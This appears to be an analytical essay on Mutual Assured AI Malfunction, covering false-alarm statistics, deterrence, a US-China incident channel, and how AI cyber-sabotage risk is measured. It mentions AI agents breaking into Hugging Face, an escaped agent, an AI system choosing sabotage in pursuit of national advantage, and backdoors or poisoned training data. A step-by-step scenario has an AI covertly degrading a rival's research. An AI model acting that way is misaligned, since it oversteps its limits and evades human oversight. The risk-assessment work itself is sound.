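Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself. (Their essay also appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds.) They argue that states that can't see one another's progress would be tempted to strike early with or without MAIM, which at least offers inspections and clearer communication. They are right that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the danger, but their reply supports MAIM better as a recommendation than as a prediction. If states can't tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary project,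 both kinds of project face the threat of sabotage, and a state gains less by holding back.

### How false alarms add up

An example with invented numbers shows how serious false alarms could be. Suppose that one foreign AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of the real bids, but they also flag 10 per cent of the other projects by mistake. The probability that a flagged project is a real bid is then

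$$P = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

Among 1,000 projects, the agencies would flag 45 of the 50 real bids and 95 of the 950 others. A state that attacks whenever the probability of a real bid is above 20 per cent would attack all 140 flagged projects, and about two-thirds of them would not be real bids.

A threshold of 20 per cent need not be reckless. If missing a real bid does harm $L$, attacking a harmless project does harm $K$ and attacks always work, a state does better to attack once the probability that a project is a real bid exceeds $K/(K+L)$. The threshold is 20 per cent when a missed bid is four times as bad as a mistaken attack, and about 0.5 per cent if the state considers it 200 times as bad. With the lower threshold, the state would attack whether or not its agencies had flagged a project, because even among the 860 unflagged projects,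 5, or 0.6 per cent, are real bids.

Better spying helps mainly if it reduces false alarms. If the agencies caught every real bid but still flagged 10 per cent of the other projects, a flagged project would have only a 34 per cent chance of being a real bid. If they instead caught no more real bids but flagged only 2 per cent of the others, the chance would be 70 per cent. Without improving its spying, the state could also wait for a second, independent source with the same error rates to flag the project. That would raise the chance to 81 per cent and cut mistaken attacks from 95 to about 10. However, the state would miss about 10 real bids instead of 5, and it might not have time to wait.

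Hendrycks and Khoja would probably dispute the figure of one in 20, because they say most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. If half of all projects were real bids, a flagged project would have a 90 per cent chance of being one. But a state that treated every such plan as a bid for dominance would be threatening its rival's largest AI companies over their ordinary business plans.

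An AI system ordered to keep its country ahead would gain from sabotaging even a harmless rival project, so its threshold for sabotage could be close to zero, apart from the risk of being blamed.

### Whether sabotage would only delay a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). The objection is that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to succeed. Wildeford and Delaney add, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a country can rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere.

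Suppose that sabotage stops a bid with probability $s$ and that a successful bid is worth $G$. Let $D$ be the extra loss from having a project sabotaged rather than stopping it voluntarily. The threat deters only if

$$sD > (1-s)G$$

If $D$ is zero, as the objection implies, even a 10 per cent chance of succeeding makes the bid worth trying. If $s$ is 0.9, $D$ must exceed a ninth of $G$ to deter the bid.

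Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that $D$ can be large. A state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. They also want to tie the threat to the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, so that rivals choose safer ones. This is the best part of their answer, because a state that gave up only the recursion would keep the data centres and everyday AI products that it might lose by defying the threat. But the approach works only if the saboteur can tell which method the rival is using.

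Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent is mixed at best, since sanctions and diplomacy did more than Stuxnet to limit the programme. Five months after they published their essay, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The case supports the claim that states will sabotage a project they fear, but it is much weaker evidence that sabotage persuades a rival to stop or keeps a dispute small.

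### Where the line would be

A nuclear strike is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps, and each one may look too small to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should trigger a Chinese response if the United States approaches superintelligence gradually.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is a usable line, because a huge fleet of AI systems building its own successors would clearly justify disruption. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. The case for deterrence depends heavily on this forecast of something nobody has observed, because rivals can't react if the recursion is too fast, and, as Delaney points out, the leading country may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone if it is too slow.

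The line is also hard to draw precisely. Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as fully autonomous research, rather than research in which AI assists people. But a company could keep a few people to approve the AI's experiments and call the work assisted. A rival would then have to judge from outside how much those people actually decided.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't defined "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The attacks on American water systems in 2026 make this example less reassuring, because they stayed well below anything likely to bring a nuclear response. A vague line may have prevented the worst attacks, but it didn't stop these smaller ones, and a country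 could approach superintelligence in similarly small steps.

### Whether the victim would hit back

Sabotage could provoke the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If the Americans expected this, China's threat of sabotage would not deter them. Delaney adds that data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack on an AI project could look like the start of a larger attack.

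Hendrycks and Khoja say that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state disrupts a rival's dangerous project before being attacked itself. This answers critics who complain that MAIM lacks the guaranteed counterstrike of mutual assured destruction (MAD). The victim of the sabotage might still retaliate, and Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder to address that worry, since a state that starts with mild measures gives its rival time to negotiate.

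They also argue that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect norms to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The argument is weak as a claim about present law. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and some governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI model is neither. The victim may also deny that it was making a bid, and in the example above, two victims in three would be telling the truth.

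### Making projects harder to disrupt

Some RAND researchers prefer almost the opposite approach. In nuclear strategy, a country that can ride out a first strike, for instance with missiles on submarines, does not need to fire quickly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War and propose making the AI industry more resilient. They hope this would deter conflict over AI and keep American progress from being interrupted. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

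Resilience could prevent some of the mistaken attacks. If it halved the chance that sabotage works, a state that considers a missed bid four times as bad as a mistaken attack would attack only if the probability that a project was a bid exceeded 33 per cent. It would therefore not attack a flagged project, for which the probability is 32 per cent. Assurance could have a similar effect by making the state less afraid of what its rival would do with better AI.

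Resilience, however, would protect a real bid just as well. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could make rivals think a bid was coming. But MAIM requires governments to leave their AI projects open to sabotage, which also leaves them open to theft and to secret loyalties. Delaney's list of policies for a government that favours MAIM includes not seeking the highest level of cybersecurity. Resilience looks better if most alarms are false, while the case for MAIM is stronger if real bids are common and a rival's success would be disastrous.

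### Secrecy against deterrence

A threat can deter only a government that knows about it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the United States "must make clear" where it stands on rival projects. Yet many of the methods they recommend are secret. Training runs have unpredictable results even when nobody interferes, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage because it helps hide sabotage. A developer whose new model is mediocre may blame its own data or engineers, in which case the sabotage has delayed the project without deterring anyone.

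Once a rival has publicly threatened sabotage, a developer has to consider that any failed training run could have been sabotaged. Suppose that a rival ruins 50 of 1,000 large training runs and that 95 of the others fail for ordinary reasons. Sabotage then caused only about one in three of the failures, so a government that retaliated after every failure would usually be punishing someone for an accident.

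Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state no matter who is behind it. This is partly true. A company that expects to lose one training run in 20 may reconsider an expensive project without knowing who would ruin it. But unless somebody explains, it can't tell which part of its work provoked the sabotage or whom to reassure. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, which fails if the rival doesn't notice the attack. Victims can reliably tell that they were attacked only when the attacker uses overt sabotage or the steps above it, which are also the steps most likely to start a war.

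A government could privately admit an act of sabotage to its rival while denying it in public. The rival's leaders would understand the threat without facing public pressure to retaliate. They would also know where to look for the intruder, so the saboteur might lose the access it needs to repeat the threat. A government that tries to prove its threat is real before carrying it out also risks losing its access.

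Secrecy also makes bluffing easier. Delaney suggests that China could plant backdoors in American models, or simply claim that it had. Because audits can't rule out a backdoor, the claim alone might lead the United States to stop trusting its own models with military work, which would do much of the damage of a real backdoor. Such a bluff would become less effective if the models kept working. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

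### Avoiding misreadings

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and China are now trying something similar for AI. On 25 September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents" the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, but neither quoted sentence defines an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

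The channel was unfinished in mid-November, and it is unclear whether it is working yet. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called it "proposed" on 12 November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the governments had set their next AI dialogue for 27 November.

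Finance and trade officials have led the US-China talks on AI so far. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says the first dialogue was part of the two countries' trade consultations, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would judge whether a rival's project was dangerous and plan any sabotage, so a warning sent to the treasury would have to be passed on to them quickly.

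Governments may also have little information to share through the channel. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has more regulation but divides the work among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety. The US government's main office for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the US government would have had nothing useful to say over a hotline until OpenAI discovered the break-in.

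Even a working channel between governments would help more with accidents than with sabotage. A government whose AI agent has escaped may want to warn the other side, but one that has secretly ruined a training run will not report it, and its denial would prove little. The channel could still prevent some false alarms by letting one government ask the other what a new data centre is for.

Trump and Xi reached another understanding in Shenzhen in November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) bases its report on Bessent's account on American television. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,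 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. If it covered sabotage, a person would have to judge each alarm before an attack. But an intelligence agency could argue that its covert operations aren't military decisions.

Inspections would do more than either agreement to reduce false alarms, because they would give governments better evidence than satellite pictures and stolen messages. Neither country wants foreign inspectors to see its best research, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the project breaks the agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would need to be sure nobody had tampered with the inspecting system, and current audits can't establish that.

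## How the risk is assessed

Analysts have to estimate from indirect evidence how likely a state is to use an AI system for covert sabotage. Intelligence agencies judge what other governments intend, researchers test what AI models can do, and databases record discovered operations. AI developers, forecasters and risk modellers turn this evidence into safety decisions, dates and probabilities. All of these methods work better for attacks that are easy to notice than for sabotage that the victim never detects.

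### What "likely" means in an intelligence assessment

Intelligence analysts consider a possible attacker's intent, capability and opportunity. A government may want to sabotage a rival's laboratory and employ skilled hackers, for example, but have no way into the laboratory's network. For reports such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, analysts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. They express their judgements using words like "likely", each of which stands for a range of probability. American analysts use a slightly different scale.

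| British term | Range | Closest American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

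A confidence level (low, moderate or high) describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but might have only low confidence in a 50 per cent chance of an attack if that estimate rests on one informer's word. Under American rules, analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

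The current US assessment dates from March 2026. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats. She expected China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to keep trying to enter American networks, partly to "create options for future disruption". Her one example of AI in a cyber operation was a case of data extortion, so the statement gives little direct evidence about sabotage. Its main prediction is also hard to test because "accelerate" has no agreed measure. The National Interest (2026) praised the full assessment's analysis of cyber threats but criticized its hedging about specific operations now under way.

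In June, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk within months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in its annual review on 3 November, judging it "highly likely" that ransomware using AI-powered malware will hit critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to the Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports the same judgement as "likely". On the British probability scale, "highly likely" means 80–90 per cent and "likely" means 55–75 per cent.

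Readers of the headline about an "AI-powered attack" could also miss that the prediction concerns ransomware, which is mostly the work of criminals. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a separate judgement about China, which he said "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and is best positioned to do so. "Highly likely" means an 80 to 90 per cent chance that China has the intent, not that it will attack. Unless there is a war, China may never see a good reason to attack.

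The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. The point about goals is probably the most useful part of the British assessment for judging sabotage, because it implies that analysts should start with the states that already sabotage their rivals.

### Counting known incidents

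Incident databases collect published cases from company reports, indictments and news stories, and count them by year, country or type of attack. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps one that covers state-sponsored cyber operations since 2005. Because these databases rely on published cases, none could include fast16, which was built in 2005, until it became public in April 2026.

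Official figures include cases that victims report privately. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* says the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. According to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, Horne has also said that hostile states were linked to 200 attacks on British infrastructure in five months and to three-quarters of such attacks over a year. These numbers are hard to compare without knowing what counted as an attack in each.

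Trends in these counts can also mislead. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which tells organisations about signs of a break-in, rose by 52 per cent in a year, so the service would probably find more break-ins even if attackers' activity had not changed. Reporting rules also leave gaps because they exempt the smallest operators, such as the British generator that hackers shut down in July.

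Databases are even less reliable on what AI contributed, because a victim can usually see the commands an intruder ran but not whether AI wrote them. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. This is decent evidence about the attacks the NCSC could examine, but a new way of hiding would be the hardest kind of new attack to find among them.

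### How long a task an AI model can complete

Researchers can test a model's capabilities without having to catch a saboteur. They give it a hacking task with a clear goal and record how often it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. From these results, it calculates a time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

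If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the horizon's doubling time, $T$, fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second. Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, but AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster one. A study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

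The direction is clear, but the tests no longer measure the best models well. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. This limit makes models look weaker than they are. AISI also timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other human times are experts' estimates.

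### Cyber ranges and the Zero Energy result

A cyber range tests whether a model can connect many such tasks into one attack. In a range called The Last Ones, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial controls, in 3 of 10 attempts.

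Those two networks were weakly defended and contained flaws that AISI had planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a range with stronger security and no planted way in. The models had to take control of a fictional company's research network. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking.

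AISI spent five months building a hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on it took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Help Net Security also reports that Google's researchers call the cost of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, but these prices would hardly be a barrier for a state.

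A government that can't get the best American models may not have to wait long for open-weight models that match them in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of 2026.

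The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since they could do better with bigger budgets or a human helper. But the results are not a floor for success against real organisations, because several features of the test made it easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines in front of them. One of Windows' main protections for passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no real users.

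### What a range leaves out

The most important omission for sabotage is a live defender. Zero Energy had automated security software, but nobody was watching the alerts or trying to remove the intruder. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, so a model might not need to evade such a team.

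AISI's earlier ranges also had no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded after a thousand noisy attempts would get the same result as one that slipped in unnoticed. In a covert operation, the noisy model would have failed, and even the unnoticed one would have shown only that it could hide for some hours.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evading detection. This suggests that models don't automatically get better at hiding as they get better at hacking, though two models from one developer can't establish a trend.

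Ranges also leave out physical effects. A range can record that a model has gained control of a pump, but not whether the pump would break or whether an engineer would notice in time. Zero Energy ended when a model obtained the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. A saboteur at that point would still have to find an experiment worth spoiling and spoil it while keeping the results believable to its scientists. Researchers could test this by having an agent alter a simulated laboratory's results while human scientists, told only that something might be wrong, try to work out what happened.

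### Developers' thresholds

AI developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model is "High" risk for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. High-risk models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development.

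Such thresholds commit a company to act before anyone suffers harm. But the company chooses and interprets the tests, and the result depends heavily on what "hardened" means. AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra took it over when given only an objective. Irregular found that the same model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be correct, because there are many degrees of hardening between an ordinary office and a well-guarded intelligence agency.

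Thresholds are also a poor measure of what states will do, because a government can train its own model or modify an open-weight one and does not have to follow any company's framework. The OpenAI definitions above concern what a model can attack, so a model could reach either level even if its attacks were easy to detect.

### Forecasts and risk models

Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps between tests and the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with contributions from more than 100 experts, noted in February that AI was automating more parts of cyberattacks but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. It also warned that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. The report came out before most of the year's cases, so its cautious account of attacks is more dated than its warning about tests.

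Forecasters put probabilities on future events and normally improve by comparing their forecasts with what happened. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of covert sabotage next year and another gives 60 per cent. The sabotage happens, but nobody notices, so it is recorded as not having happened. The first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second 0.36, where lower is better. If the truth were known, they would score 0.81 and 0.16. The worse forecast therefore gets the better score, and forecasters who learn from such scores will underestimate the risk of hidden operations.

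Quantitative risk models divide the problem into smaller estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for several kinds of cyberattack by estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. In its simplest form, such a model multiplies the four:

$$\text{yearly harm} = N \times f \times p \times H$$

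If 5 attackers each make 4 attempts a year, with a 10 per cent chance of success and $10 million of harm per success, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If each of the four estimates could be half or double the true value, the result could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the true figure to 16 times it. The model is still useful for comparing policies, because it shows which estimate matters and where a defence would help. For hidden sabotage, though, investigators can't properly observe how often attackers try or how likely they are to succeed, and a precise result may hide that these figures are guesses.

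### The operations nobody discovers

All these methods suffer from the same gap, because the most successful hidden sabotage never enters the data. If investigators know of $k$ operations and discover a share $d$ of them, the total is roughly

$$N = \frac{k}{d}$$

Six known operations would mean a total of about 12 if investigators discover half of all operations, or about 60 if they discover a tenth.

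The count of six can't settle which total is right, because it is similarly likely in both cases. If there were 12 operations, each with a 50 per cent chance of discovery, investigators would find exactly six about 23 per cent of the time. If there were 60, each with a 10 per cent chance, they would find exactly six about 17 per cent of the time. An analyst who thought the two cases equally probable beforehand should now favour the smaller total by only 57 to 43. A rise in the count is also hard to interpret, because better detection could cause it. If the chance of discovery, $d$, rose from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected number of known operations would double from 6 to 12, even if the true number stayed at 60.

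To learn more, analysts need evidence about $d$ itself. One method, borrowed from biologists who count fish, compares two independent searches. If the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ operations, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2 / m$. For example, if one security company finds six operations, another finds four and two are on both lists, the estimate is 12. If only one is on both lists, the estimate is 24. The method assumes that every operation is equally easy to find, but both companies will tend to find the clumsy ones, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

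A laboratory could ask a friendly team to hide 20 faults in its software. If the laboratory's defenders found 8, they would know they catch about 40 per cent of faults of that kind. A foreign intelligence service might hide its faults better, so the defenders could catch a smaller share of those.

Undiscovered operations also differ from the known ones. Investigators find the attacks that crash computers, spread too far or hit dozens of towns at once, which makes saboteurs look less skilled than they are. But an operation can stay hidden because it had no effect, so we can't conclude that hidden sabotage usually works.

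No state is publicly known to have degraded a rival's AI research. If ten such operations had taken place and each had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, there would be a 35 per cent chance that all ten were still unknown. If each had a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that all ten were still unknown would be about 0.1 per cent. The lack of known cases is therefore reassuring only if such sabotage is easy to detect, and researchers' audits of tampered models give little reason to think it is.

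### When every failure looks like sabotage

The opposite mistake is to treat every unexplained failure as an attack. Research projects often fail for ordinary reasons, and an analyst who expects perfect concealment can always interpret a lack of evidence as a sign of the saboteur's skill.

A search that finds nothing should lower the estimate. Suppose an analyst gives a 20 per cent chance that somebody sabotaged a failed project, and a thorough search would find traces of sabotage 60 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

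$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 9\%$$

The remaining 9 per cent chance may justify another search, but an analyst whose estimate stays at 20 per cent after several clean searches is no longer taking the results into account.

Excessive suspicion can do as much harm as a saboteur. In the 1960s and early 1970s, James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, became convinced that the Soviet Union had a mole inside the agency. His search never found one, but it damaged the careers of several innocent officers and hampered the CIA's work against the Soviet Union.

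### Assessing one scenario

An analyst can avoid both mistakes by breaking a scenario into steps. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system run by a particular government will slow a particular rival's AI research by at least three months, without the rival recognising the cause within a year. This requires six steps, and the table gives the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probabilities are illustrative judgements, with a plausible range in brackets.

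| Step | Evidence for it | What is missing | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government wants to slow the research | Past sabotage of weapons programmes, public proposals to sabotage AI projects | Leaders' actual plans | 70% (50–90%) | Moderate |
| It gives the operation to an AI system | The US Army's plans for hacking agents | Any known system that can choose its own operations | 40% (20–70%) | Low |
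| The system gets into the rival's network | State-linked intrusions in 2026, Zero Energy | A test against a leading laboratory's defenders | 85% (70–95%) | Moderate |
| It finds a change that would do damage | fast16, experiments with poisoned training data | Any test of an agent doing this by itself | 50% (25–70%) | Low |
| The change costs the rival three months | Backdoors that survived later training in small models | A measured delay from any real case | 50% (30–70%) | Low |
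| The rival doesn't recognise the cause for a year | fast16, the second Polish heat plant | A test of hiding for more than a few days | 30% (10–60%) | Low |

Multiplying the middle estimates for the six steps gives a probability of about 1.8 per cent. The low ends of the ranges give 0.05 per cent and the high ends 18 per cent. On the scale used in British intelligence assessments, the scenario is somewhere between a remote chance and highly unlikely. Confidence is low because four of the six steps rest on evidence from other situations, and one good test could change the estimate several-fold.

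The estimated risk depends heavily on how many times the system tries. If the first two steps happen and the system makes ten independent attempts, the probability of at least one success rises to about 14 per cent. Real attempts would be less independent, but agents that are cheap to run could still pose a risk even if each attempt usually fails.

The steps also affect one another. A government that trusts an AI system with such an operation has probably tested it first, which makes the later steps more likely than they would be for a careless government. This is the reason to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened.

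Human officers using AI as a tool could carry out the same sabotage. Removing the second step and leaving the other estimates unchanged gives a probability of about 4.5 per cent for a single attempt. Much of the evidence in the table is about sabotage in general, so it supports the version with human officers at least as well as the one with an autonomous system.

### What would change the estimate

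A test in which an agent stayed hidden from live defenders for several weeks would raise the estimate most, because it would make the least likely step more probable. Leaked orders for a system with a lasting national objective would raise the probability of the second step. Evidence linking a hidden change in a laboratory's training software to a state would matter a great deal, as would signs that a foreign service was collecting details of how a rival trains its models. Another successful break-in would add little, because the estimate for the third step is already high.

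The estimate would fall if defenders on realistic test ranges regularly caught agents within hours, or if laboratories found most of the faults that friendly teams had planted. Regularly comparing important results across separately run computers would also make the last step harder for a saboteur. A government's promise never to sabotage AI research would lower the estimate only slightly, since a government planning secret sabotage could make the same promise.

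Some indicators concern a single suspicious failure. Suppose investigators think there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody sabotaged a failed training run, and they repeat the run on clean, isolated computers with freshly installed software. If the failure would disappear 90 per cent of the time after sabotage but only 20 per cent of the time after an ordinary fault, the probability of sabotage would rise to about 8 per cent if it disappeared and fall to about 0.3 per cent if it came back. An ordinary fault would be far more likely in either case, so the investigators should next compare the two sets of software rather than accuse a rival.
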